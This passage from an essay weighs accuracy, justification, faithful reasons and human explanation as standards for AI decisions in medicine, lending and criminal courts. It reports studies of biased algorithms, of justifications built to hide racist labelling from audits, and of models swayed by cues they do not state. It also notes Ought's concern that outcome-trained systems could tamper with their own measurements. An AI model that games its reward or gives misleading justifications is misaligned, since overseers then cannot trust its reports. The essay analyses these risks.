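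In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) recommend justifiability as a standard that regulators could use to judge medical tools that are not explainable. They limit this argument to trust and the patient's experience, and acknowledge that explainability also helps people audit systems, analyse errors, contest decisions and assign legal responsibility.

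### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The strongest real example in this debate is the biased health algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues investigated in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically selected those above the 97th percentile for a programme of extra care. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

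The difference arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of care, and the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm predicted cost well. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Obermeyer's group calculated that removing the bias would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

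The philosophers who presented Dave's case use this finding to argue that transparency gives people the wrong information. Most systems rely on proxies that correlate with whatever makes a decision correct. Someone could know exactly how the algorithm calculated expected cost and still not know whether it was choosing the right patients. The algorithm was unfair to Black patients if extra care should go to the sickest people, but expected cost could be a good guide if care should go to those who would benefit most. People therefore have to decide what the programme is for before they can judge whether the algorithm serves that purpose.

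This is a good argument against relying on transparency alone, but the case also shows why transparency is useful. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause because they knew what the algorithm was designed to predict and could compare its scores with patients' health. They write that without a system's training data, objective and method, researchers "can only guess" at the mechanism behind a disparity. Knowing the mechanism also led to a remedy. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure, according to Chicago Booth.

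A written justification for each selected patient would probably not have exposed the problem. These patients typically had several chronic illnesses, so it would have been easy to write a sound case for helping each of them. The algorithm harmed sicker Black patients who scored just below the cut-off, and their exclusion became visible only when the researchers compared whole groups.

### Good reasons for biased decisions

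The same two philosophers discuss a case in which good reasons for individual decisions hide bias in a bank's system. The bank refuses a loan to Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680. The secondary model's justification is that applicants with his income need a score of 720. But the primary model typically rejects similar white applicants only when their scores are 660 or lower. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who sees one case at a time may approve every decision. The philosophers propose that auditors compare the justifications across many cases and look for inconsistent standards.

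In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) tested how well such an audit might work. They used the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose risk of reoffending had been scored by COMPAS, a commercial program. They then built a program to defend any "high risk" or "low risk" label, correct or not.

Their program looked for a group that included the defendant and whose members had reoffended significantly more or less often than average. It might, for example, defend a low-risk label by citing the reoffending rate of people who faced a felony charge and had two juvenile felony convictions. It could combine up to two facts about the charge and the criminal record, but could not mention race, sex or age. Anyone could check its claims against 4,937 past cases. Because the program tried every possible combination, some groups would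 look significant by chance.

The researchers used the program to defend four sets of labels for another 1,235 defendants. They also simulated an audit in which, for each justification, the auditors found all the defendants it could describe and counted how many had received the same label.

| Source of the labels | Labels the program could defend | Average agreement in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91.5% | 67% |
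| What the defendants later did | 91.7% | 66% |
| A ranking by race | 88.2% | 61% |
| Chance | 83.2% | 49% |

For 68.5 per cent of the defendants, the program could defend either label. The racist labels did only slightly worse in the audit than perfectly accurate ones, and Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold for separating honest justifications from manipulative ones.

A different test exposed the racist system more clearly. The researchers wrote their own justifications, each with up to three facts, and allowed race as one of them. Agreement rose from 62 to 92 per cent for the racist labels, but by less than two percentage points for the other three sets. This test used only the defendants' records and the decisions, so auditors could run it without asking the institution for reasons.

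Zhou and Joachims designed their program to mislead, and a group statistic is a much weaker argument than the one about Dave's meals. An expert might reject many of the program's justifications. But the experiment shows that reasons can be true, simple and relevant to the case and still be little evidence that an answer is right, if somebody can produce such reasons for both answers.

### An accurate system against one that gives arguments

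Defenders of justifiability also have to explain what a user should do when the more accurate system gives no reasons. Dave's philosophers imagine two systems. System A is right 99 per cent of the time and gives only its answer. System B is right 80 per cent of the time and adds an argument. When they disagree, a supporter of the accuracy view would always follow A. The philosophers reply that B's argument may contain a fact that shows A is wrong. If A recommends a drug and B points out that the patient is allergic to it, A's overall record is no reason to give the drug.

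This is correct when the reader can tell that B's argument is decisive. How often B's arguments should change a decision depends on how well readers can tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose that both systems answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

- A is right and B is wrong in 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.20 = 1,980 cases.
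- A is wrong and B is right in 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 80 cases.

A is therefore right in 1,980 of the 2,060 disagreements, or about 96 per cent. Now assume that a reader accepts B's argument 90 per cent of the time when B is right, and a fraction w of the time when B is wrong. These acceptance rates are assumptions for the sake of the example. Among the disagreements in which the reader accepts B's argument, the share in which B is right is

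(80 × 0.9) / (80 × 0.9 + 1,980 × w) = 72 / (72 + 1,980w)

This share is above one half only if 1,980w is less than 72, so w must be below about 3.6 per cent. If the reader accepts 30 per cent of B's wrong arguments, there are 594 wrong acceptances and 72 right ones, so B is right in only 72 of 666 cases, or about 11 per cent. A reader who sided with B whenever its argument seemed convincing would usually be wrong.

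Dropping the assumption of independent errors would not help B much. Even if B were right every time A was wrong, B would be right in 100 disagreements and wrong in 2,000. The reader would still have to reject more than 95 per cent of B's wrong arguments.

The philosophers accept that bad arguments can fool people, but they consider this separate from whether a good argument has force. They say people find errors in other people's reasoning more easily than in their own, which is why scientists use peer review. They also expect an argument for a wrong answer to contain a mistake of fact or reasoning. But that mistake may be an omission, which a reader who doesn't know the whole case can miss. Only experiments can show whether real readers come close to the 3.6 per cent limit.

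The philosophers would prefer a system that is as reliable as A and can also justify its answers, but a similar difficulty would arise. If the reader rejected 10 per cent of the arguments for the system's right answers and 70 per cent of those for its wrong ones, they would reject 990 right answers and 70 wrong ones. The system would be right in 93 per cent of the cases in which the reader rejected its argument.

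Arguments can still help a hospital decide which cases to check again. In the example with 30 per cent wrong acceptances, B's argument convinced the reader in 666 cases, which include 72 of A's 100 mistakes. A random sample of 666 of A's answers would contain about seven mistakes. If the hospital can settle the cases where B convinced the reader another way, such as with a further test, B's arguments can improve its decisions even though they are imperfect and B is less accurate than A.

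### Explanation quality as a measure of performance

The philosophers treat justifiability as an addition to accuracy. In *Explanation as Evaluation* (2026), Groth, Cochez and colleagues go further and define a system's performance as the aggregate quality of the explanations it gives. They use "explanation" broadly enough to include what others would call a justification.

Proponents of this view argue for it because test answers are often missing or out of date. A system that predicts the outcome of legal appeals may do well on old cases and fail after a change in the law. In scientific research, there may be no known answer yet. Reviewers and judges already handle this problem by examining the evidence and reasoning behind a conclusion. If a machine learning system gives explanations, people can assess those explanations in a similar way while the system is in use.

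The method has three phases. During design and development, the people responsible choose which qualities of an explanation to measure. These can include logical qualities, such as whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, and rhetorical qualities, such as clarity and persuasiveness. During deployment, the system produces an explanation along with each output. During evaluation, people or programs score the explanations.

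Groth and colleagues tried this on a clinical trial of INM-176, an experimental drug for Alzheimer-type dementia. They asked language models to explain why it was more effective than donepezil, the standard drug. One set of explanations was meant to be sound and coherent but unclear and unpersuasive. The other was meant to be clear and persuasive but unsound and incoherent. Other language models then scored the texts from 1 to 5, first without any special role and then in the role of a lay reader. These are the scores for the unsound explanations:

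| Quality | Claude, no role | Claude as a lay reader | Other grader, in either role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Coherence | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Clarity | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Persuasiveness | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Claude attributed the higher scores to its lack of medical knowledge in the lay role. The same text could therefore look poor or good depending on which reader the grader imitated. Groth and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the intended qualities in almost all cases. But without a role, both graders gave the lowest possible mark for persuasiveness to a text meant to persuade.

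The trial also could not show that explanation quality reflects accuracy. Both sets of explanations defended the same conclusion about the drug, so they were either both right or both wrong, yet their scores differed widely. Groth and colleagues did not measure correctness, and one trial question would not have been enough to measure it.

Elsewhere in the paper they call explanation quality a "proxy" for performance. This is a more useful claim than the definition, because researchers can test it. Let p be a system's accuracy, q₁ the average score of its explanations for right answers, and q₀ the average score for wrong answers. Its overall score is

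Q = p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀

If q₁ and q₀ are equal, Q gives no information about accuracy. For Q to be informative, the system has to give worse explanations when it is wrong, and the graders have to notice the difference without knowing the answer. Comparing two systems by Q also requires them to have similar values of q₁ and similar values of q₀. Otherwise, a less accurate system can score higher because it writes better. Suppose one system is right 90 per cent of the time and scores 3.5 for right answers and 3.0 for wrong ones, which gives it a Q of 3.45. Another is right only 70 per cent of the time but writes better, scoring 4.5 and 4.0. Its Q is 4.35, although it makes three times as many mistakes.

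Some evidence suggests that accurate predictions and good reasons do not always go together. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) finds that language models match patients to clinical trials with reasonable accuracy, but their rationales fall short on all four qualities in the paper's title. In the dementia study by Su and colleagues, training models to write expert-approved rationales before answering made their predictions worse.

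Evaluators could correct for such differences by estimating q₁ and q₀ for each system, but they would need cases with known answers, which Groth and colleagues hope to do without. A modest number of cases might be enough to start. The hospital could then monitor explanation scores while it waited for more results, and repeat the comparison whenever the system or the patients changed. It would also have to choose its graders carefully, since an automatic grader may reward fluent writing.

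Formal proofs come closest to meeting these conditions, since a proof checker accepts only valid ones. Forecasts can never fully meet them. A doctor could argue soundly from all the available evidence that a new drug will probably work, and the drug could still fail in its trial.

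## The view that the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision

Supporters of this view want to know what produced a system's decisions because they expect the same thing to produce the next ones. An argument from the 78-year-old woman's CURB-65 score supports admitting her whichever system prints it, but it helps the hospital predict a system's advice about the next patient only if the system used that argument. System A did use it, so its advice should change for a patient who breathes normally and has low urea. System B will recommend admitting that patient too if the X-ray came from a portable machine.

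Something close to System B has existed. Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images. She warns that such a model can become much less accurate when a hospital buys new machines.

A faithful reason for one decision doesn't always show how a system makes the others. A bank's model may refuse one applicant because of his debts and the next because of her postcode. People therefore need to know the general rule, or at least how the system responds when the facts change. To learn this, some researchers would build models simple enough to read in full. Others would divide the work into steps that people can check, or test whether a system responds to the considerations that matter.

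### Models that people can read

Rudin wants developers to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of training a second model to explain an opaque one. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which ones.

A second model can closely match a system's predictions and still misrepresent the reasons for them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Race correlates with both in the data Rudin has studied, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race, which would wrongly suggest to defendants that race was the reason. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake when they fitted their own formula to the scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk program, and concluded that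 COMPAS depended on race. The company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so outsiders could not settle the dispute by reading it.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, trained a readable alternative on records from Broward County, Florida. It estimates the probability that a defendant will face a new charge within two years that leads to a conviction. An algorithm chose these conditions and points from the data:

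| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under at the time of the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanour charges | 1 |
| Any charge within the last three years | 1 |

The total becomes a probability through the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − score))

so scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 mean risks of about 12, 27, 50 and 73 per cent. A 30-year-old with five earlier misdemeanour charges, one of them last year, scores 3. The defendant can see that the same record at the age of 32 would give a risk of 50 per cent, and can object if the court has recorded a charge wrongly.

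Such errors matter more in complicated systems. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistyped one input in a hundred, independently of the others, about 73 per cent of assessments would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three inputs, the figure would be about 3 per cent. A judge can also see that the points score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and can consider that separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

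Finding a short model that predicts well is a difficult search problem. An algorithm called CORELS looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. On the Broward data, CORELS produced a list that predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

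Doctors also use points scores. One, 2HELPS2B, rates a patient's risk of seizures from 0 to 7, with one point for an earlier seizure and the rest for patterns in a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 670 short recordings from a hospital in Taiwan. Of the 347 recordings that scored at least 1, 295 came from patients with a history of seizures. Because the score is readable, a doctor can see how much it relies on the medical history and can expect it to miss risks where that history is incomplete.

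A readable rule can still be wrong. When Wang and colleagues used the same method in Kentucky, it produced a rule with three conditions about the number of earlier arrests and none about age. Reoffending peaked between the ages of 18 and 29 in Broward but in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky. Readable models trained in Broward did 4.6 to 12 per cent worse on Kentucky defendants than models trained in Kentucky. An official in Kentucky who read the Broward score could question the point given for youth, but the researchers needed test data to measure the loss in performance.

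A readable rule may also lack a justification, as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline did. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) includes a score for poisonous mushrooms that subtracts five points for an almond smell. A mushroom picker can see exactly how the model works, but not why mushrooms that smell of almonds should be safer.

Rudin proposes a law that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would forbid opaque models where an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. Both proposals would allow an opaque model that was clearly more accurate, so her requirement is less absolute than the title of her paper suggests. She had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model, though she had worked mostly with records and measurements, where simple models do best.

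### Steps that people can supervise

People cannot use a points score to review a scientific literature or plan a policy. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) recommend dividing such work into steps that people understand. They wrote it for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant.

Developers of an outcome-based system adjust all its parts together until its final results score well. One example is MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at expert level. Training adjusted its three networks together to choose winning moves, so the network that appears to model how the game changes after each move need not represent the game in a way that people could recognise.

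Developers of a process-based system give each part a task that makes sense on its own, and people supervise how the part does it. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare this approach to building the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers could not learn from a long series of similar launches, so they based their confidence on understanding the parts and the plan for deploying them.

They apply the same idea to the question of whether someone should take iron supplements. The system would first clarify the question and search for studies. For each study, it would check whether the participants resembled the person asking, whether the study was a randomised trial or an analysis of several trials, and whether the risk of bias was acceptable. It would discard studies that failed any check and summarise the rest. If none remained, it would broaden the question and start again. Each step passes its result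 to the next, so a reader who disagrees with the answer can see which studies the system used and why it rejected the others.

Ought gives two main reasons for working this way. Nobody can train a system on the 30-year effects of a policy without waiting 30 years, but people can judge today whether each step of a forecast is reasonable. Training on outcomes also rewards a system for anything that raises its score, so a sufficiently capable system might interfere with the measurements instead of doing the work.

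Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that developers could almost always improve a system on any single measure by training its parts together, but the parts would then gradually lose their separate meanings. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones.

Dividing the task also leaves each step partly opaque. A network that checks studies for bias might rely on the journal's name, and people could not tell this from the network's role in a sensible process. Dividing the task would still make the shortcut easier to find, because people could test that network separately on studies they had already assessed. A chain of thought offers less assurance, since its steps need not determine the answer.

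### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas and others applied a similar demand to ethics in a 2026 article in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance from moral competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university. A language model performs well if its outputs are morally acceptable, and it is competent if it bases those outputs on morally relevant considerations. Haas and others think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving acceptably in widespread use.

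The researchers think existing tests cannot establish competence because models have already been trained on the standard moral problems and commentary on them. They therefore want new problems in which testers vary the details. For example, a competent model's judgment of a lie to a spouse should depend on whether the lie protects a surprise party, which matters morally, but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

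Irrelevant details affect some models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short stories about things like a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before moral problems. When the problem had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the unpleasant stories lowered one small model's average probability of choosing the right action by about 30 percentage points.

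Shaw and colleagues also asked models to judge 250 disputes from an online forum and give brief reasons. The stories changed the probability of some verdicts by as much as 28 percentage points on average, but the moral values in the written reasons did not vary significantly. The models therefore seem to have responded to something they did not mention. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers sorted the reasons into only five broad categories, such as care and fairness, and the same value can support opposite verdicts. Three of the four models were also very small.

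*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from eight newer models. The researchers wrote 1,000 short moral cases with the help of language models, then added irrelevant stories, details or old chat histories. The models listed the morally relevant features of each version. The researchers converted the lists into numerical vectors and measured their similarity, with a maximum score of 1. Similarity averaged between 0.80 and 0.86 for lists from the same case with and without the additions, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

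The models in this study made no decisions, so they might list the right features but decide on other grounds if they had to make one. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same generic list every time. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Shaw and colleagues.

These tests resemble the robustness analysis that Durán and Jongsma recommend, and a system could pass many of them without stating any reasons. But someone has to decide which considerations are relevant. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that existing measures use human judgements as the standard, which is a problem for models that serve people with different values. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, so even a faithful account of one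 answer might be a poor guide to the next.

### Justifications given in bad faith

An institution may have a motive to hide the basis of its decisions. Zhou and Joachims built their program with this situation in mind, to justify any risk label for a Florida defendant with a true statistic about similar people. In their simulation, outsiders could see the defendants' records, the labels and the justifications, but not how the institution chose the labels or the statistics.

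The program could produce justifications for racist labels almost as often as for accurate ones. Even a system designed to discriminate could therefore have given most defendants a simple justification that passed a statistical check.

Someone who inspects only one case cannot detect such a system, just as a banker who saw only Sam's loan application could not detect the double standard. The truth of the statistic does not depend on how the institution chose the label, and a defendant cannot know how many unhelpful statistics the program rejected.

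An auditor with all the cases can look for contradictions between the justifications, but these still reveal little. The researchers measured, among other things, the share of defendants with the same justification who also had the same label. When the program had to give everyone a justification, this share was 89 per cent for the racist labels and 91 per cent for the accurate ones. When each justification could cite three facts instead of two, both figures rose to about 99 per cent, and the figure for the racist labels was very slightly higher.

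Auditors can learn more by testing race as an explanation themselves. When the researchers allowed race as one of the facts, the share of labels that the program could justify rose by 11 percentage points for the racist system and by four to six points for the others, so a small rise is weak evidence that a system is racist. Auditors also need to think of the hidden factor and have data on it. Zhou and Joachims conclude that giving outsiders access to many decisions may do more to expose unfair systems than a right to an explanation.

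An auditor cannot solve the problem just by running a standard explanation tool. Zhou and Joachims cite earlier research in which a model made racist decisions but led LIME to attribute them to harmless features. Rudin's proposal offers better protection. If a court had to use the published Broward score, anyone could recalculate a defendant's risk and would notice if the label did not follow from the score. The designers could still choose conditions that stand in for race, but defendants could see those conditions and challenge them.

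### The comparison with human experts

Critics reply that human experts often misreport their own reasons, as the doctors Clancey questioned seemed to do, and still receive licences to practise. Zhou and Joachims acknowledge that a person can decide first and invent a reason afterwards, and that others can hardly prove it. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Some doubt these experiments, but if the results are right, few helpers would have named the smell as their reason.

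Supporters of the view can answer that a medical licence does not depend on what doctors say about their own thinking. Medical schools know how they trained their students, and senior doctors watch them treat patients for years before they work alone, which is a form of process supervision. Doctors also have different weaknesses, so a second doctor may notice what the first one missed. If fifty hospitals install System B, all fifty will have the same shortcut, and asking the system again will not help.

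Machines are also easier to examine than people. A hospital can run System B again without the note about the X-ray machine, but it cannot erase a doctor's memory of a patient and ask for a fresh opinion. Since evidence about the reasons behind a decision is easier to get from a machine, it is reasonable to require more of it.

These answers do not show that unfaithful reasons make a system unfit for use. A hospital that trusts doctors because of their training and record should be willing to trust a system if it has equally good evidence of how the system will handle new cases, even if the system's written reasons are unreliable. Such evidence is hardest to get for rare conditions, hospitals that often change their equipment, and decisions whose results take years to appear, so a hospital gains most in these cases from knowing what the system's decisions are based on.

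## The view that the people responsible must be able to explain the decision

Supporters of this view place the duty to give reasons on people. A hospital could use an opaque system as long as a doctor there could explain each decision. Some supporters argue that this requirement leads to better results, and others argue that people have a right to an explanation whatever the results.

### Accurate systems and the people who use them

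Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, begins by granting London and Krishnan's premise that outcomes are what matter. In high-stakes work a person usually makes the final decision, so a system's accuracy affects patients only through what people do with its advice. People would have to follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but experiments suggest that they often fail to do so.

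Buijsman cites a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and others in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They gave an answer, saw the answer of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could then change their own. They earned extra money for each correct answer. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the system and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time, which Buijsman gives as the reason the system did not help.

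Stubbornness cannot be the whole reason. Suppose that participants switched in 28 per cent of disagreements, whether or not the system was right. With only two possible answers, the gain in accuracy would be

0.28 × (0.86 − 0.555) ≈ 0.085

because the cases in which only the system is right outnumber those in which only the person is right by the difference between their accuracies. The participants should therefore have reached about 64 per cent. Perhaps they tended to switch at the wrong moments, or the system did worse than usual on the reviews they saw. Ignoring good advice wastes most of its benefit, but it does not make people less accurate than they were alone.

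The second experiment found the opposite problem. In 2022, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with a system's help. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. They spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material. Experienced recruiters did better than the others when using the less accurate system, but worse when using the more accurate one.

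Telling people how accurate a system is may not correct either problem. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and others, participants agreed with a system 81 per cent of the time when they believed it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when they believed it was 60 per cent accurate.

These figures compare people with and without a system, or systems of different accuracy, so they do not show whether reasons would have helped. Buijsman concedes that common kinds of explanation have made little difference in experiments, although a few designed for a particular task have reduced over-reliance. The recruiters' problem seems to have been inattention, which an employer could try to solve by reorganising the work.

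But reorganising the work is also difficult. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the system's advice may not be enough, since the participants in the hotel experiment did so. Training can also backfire. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, those who used GPT-4 on a business problem that it handled badly did 23 per cent worse than those who worked without it. The loss was 29 per cent for consultants who had been given brief training on the model and 16 per cent for those who had not.

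Buijsman accepts that if people get better results with an opaque system despite all this, no one can object to it on the grounds of outcomes. The trials London wants would count the mistakes of doctors who ignored the system or followed it blindly. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on test-set accuracy alone, but they do little to weaken London's full proposal.

Buijsman's second argument from outcomes is that explanations help institutions correct their mistakes over time. Someone who knows the reasoning behind a decision can point out what is wrong with it, and the institution can then avoid repeating the error. Sometimes anybody can guess the cause from the error alone, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for a traffic light and slowed the car on a motorway, but most errors are harder to diagnose. Buijsman admits that hopes for targeted repairs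 may be partly wishful thinking, because developers who find a cause can often do little except retrain the system on different data.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, describe how a doctor who sees that a prediction rested mainly on a patient's weight and blood glucose can consider whether that makes sense, and can report a fault that may affect many other patients. This is harder with scans. If an explanation highlights the kidney, the doctor still cannot tell whether the system recognised a kidney or something else in the same place.

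### Explaining a decision without the system

Buijsman concludes that an opaque system may support a high-stakes decision if a person can explain that decision without referring to the system. This condition counts against systems that produce the decision and leave a person to approve it, but it allows systems that do a different part of the work. Buijsman gives three examples of such systems.

The first system helps doctors diagnose sepsis. It lists possible diagnoses and suggests the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that any colleague can read. The second system belongs to a health insurer. It scores claims and automatically pays those with high scores. Employees examine the others without any advice from the system, so whoever refuses a claim can give their own reasons.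 The third screens breast X-rays in Sweden. One radiologist and one AI system read each image independently, and either can send a woman for more tests. This arrangement found more cancers with less work than the usual reading by two radiologists.

The Swedish example does not fit the rule well. If only the system flags an image, the radiologist has seen nothing suspicious, so nobody can explain the woman's recall without mentioning the system. Buijsman replies that a radiologist looked at every woman's images and that another will handle the follow-up. But Buijsman also calls the recall a high-stakes decision, because false alarms can have very serious consequences. The best defence of the recall is the system's record of finding cancers, which is the kind of defence London gives. In the sepsis example, less goes unexplained. The doctor can explain the diagnosis from the tests, but may not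 be able to explain why the system never suggested a different test.

The rule also limits what a hospital can gain from a system that is better than its staff. A doctor can work out the 78-year-old woman's CURB-65 score and explain her admission without a machine. But suppose her score was 1 and an accurate system still advised admission, because of a pattern doctors do not know about. If the doctor could find no other reason to admit her, the rule would count against following the advice, even if patients like her often die at home. Buijsman could answer that many doctors would ignore such advice anyway, but a trial would be needed to test this.

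### What doctors must be able to tell their patients

Medical ethicists have a more specific version of this view, about what doctors need to know before they act on a system's output. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) contrasts two positions. The "Validation View", which is close to London's position, requires only that the system be properly tested. The "Explanation View" also requires that the doctor have an after-the-fact explanation of why the system produced its output. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together.

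In one of Holm's examples, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor, like Alice's, cannot say why this treatment is more promising than the alternatives. In evidence-based medicine, doctors are supposed to fit research findings to a patient's circumstances and values, and Holm argues that they cannot take responsibility for evidence they do not understand. But Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a validated system when no shared decision is involved.

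Critics object that after-the-fact explanations misdescribe how a system works. Holm answers that idealised scientific models do this too. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. However, scientists have tested the gas law and know when it fails. Holm acknowledges that explanation methods for AI still have to reach that standard.

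A bigger problem for Holm is that the example, like Alice's, seems to call for a justification, so it supports the position of Muralidharan and colleagues at least as well as it supports the Explanation View. The Explanation View adds that the doctor is responsible for the argument, so that a patient has someone to question.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think that doctors mostly need to know why they should rely on a system. They call this an institutional explanation. The organisations that design and install a system would tell doctors what it is for, how medical staff shaped it, what its developers did to avoid bias and who will check its accuracy over time. A doctor might learn, for example, that developers trained a skin-cancer system mainly on images of light-skinned people. The doctor would then have a reason to be careful with its advice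 about a patient with dark skin, without needing to know anything about the system's calculations.

Theunissen and Browning compare this with the consent form a patient signs before surgery. The form reassures patients only because they already trust the training, licensing and supervision of surgeons. An institutional explanation could give doctors similar grounds for trusting a system. But it would not help the woman with breast cancer choose between operations, because it would be the same for every patient.

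### Contesting a decision

Other arguments for this view do not depend on explanations improving outcomes. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, whom Buijsman discusses, argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests. They have to plan around the rules that institutions apply to them and be able to object when an institution applies a rule wrongly. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues from democratic legitimacy. Organisations that use AI systems gain power over other people, and good results do not show that they have the authority to use that power.

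An institution could partly meet these demands by publishing what its system is for, how often it is wrong and how to appeal. Buijsman thinks this would let people object to the system as a whole. It would not be enough for someone who accepts the system in general but believes it made a mistake in their case.

For individual cases, researchers often recommend counterfactual explanations, which describe how the output would change if some of the inputs were different. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Such explanations are easy to understand, and people can produce them with little effort and without inspecting the model's internals.

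Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask how far counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions. They define contestability as providing information that someone can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. To start a review, the information need only show a serious possibility of error. For simplicity, they consider decisions that a machine makes without human involvement.

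Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a past decision from recourse, which means getting a better decision next time. People seeking recourse need to know about things they can change, such as their savings, while people contesting a decision often need to know about things they can't change, such as their race or age, so a single counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes.

Their main example of possible discrimination is Kyle Behm, a real applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To contest this, he would need to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, and to show that his disorder had lowered the score but did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual but have no such evidence.

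Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and the institution can choose which to disclose. A company might tell a rejected applicant that one more year of experience would have been enough, but not that he would also have got an interview if he were white. Combinations of features matter too, because a model might still reject a Black woman if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With n yes-or-no features that the company has no right to consider, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

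A model can also be wrong about someone without discriminating. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated him lower if he were not vegan. This pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but it does not apply to Yaojun, who has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good argument against the rating if he knows enough medicine to see it.

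Counterfactuals are a poor way to find clerical errors. If a bank has recorded Aisha's debts wrongly and refuses her a mortgage, she will discover the mistake only if the bank happens to mention her ratio of debt to income. The bank could instead show her its record and ask her to check it.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with the help of a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. The limit is necessary because a person with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Case workers cost money, and well-off people may be better able to use what they learn to manipulate later decisions. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is acceptable. Their proposal would shift some power to the applicant, but it would not replace the comparisons across many decisions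 that Zhou and Joachims recommend for exposing unfair systems.

### What the law requires

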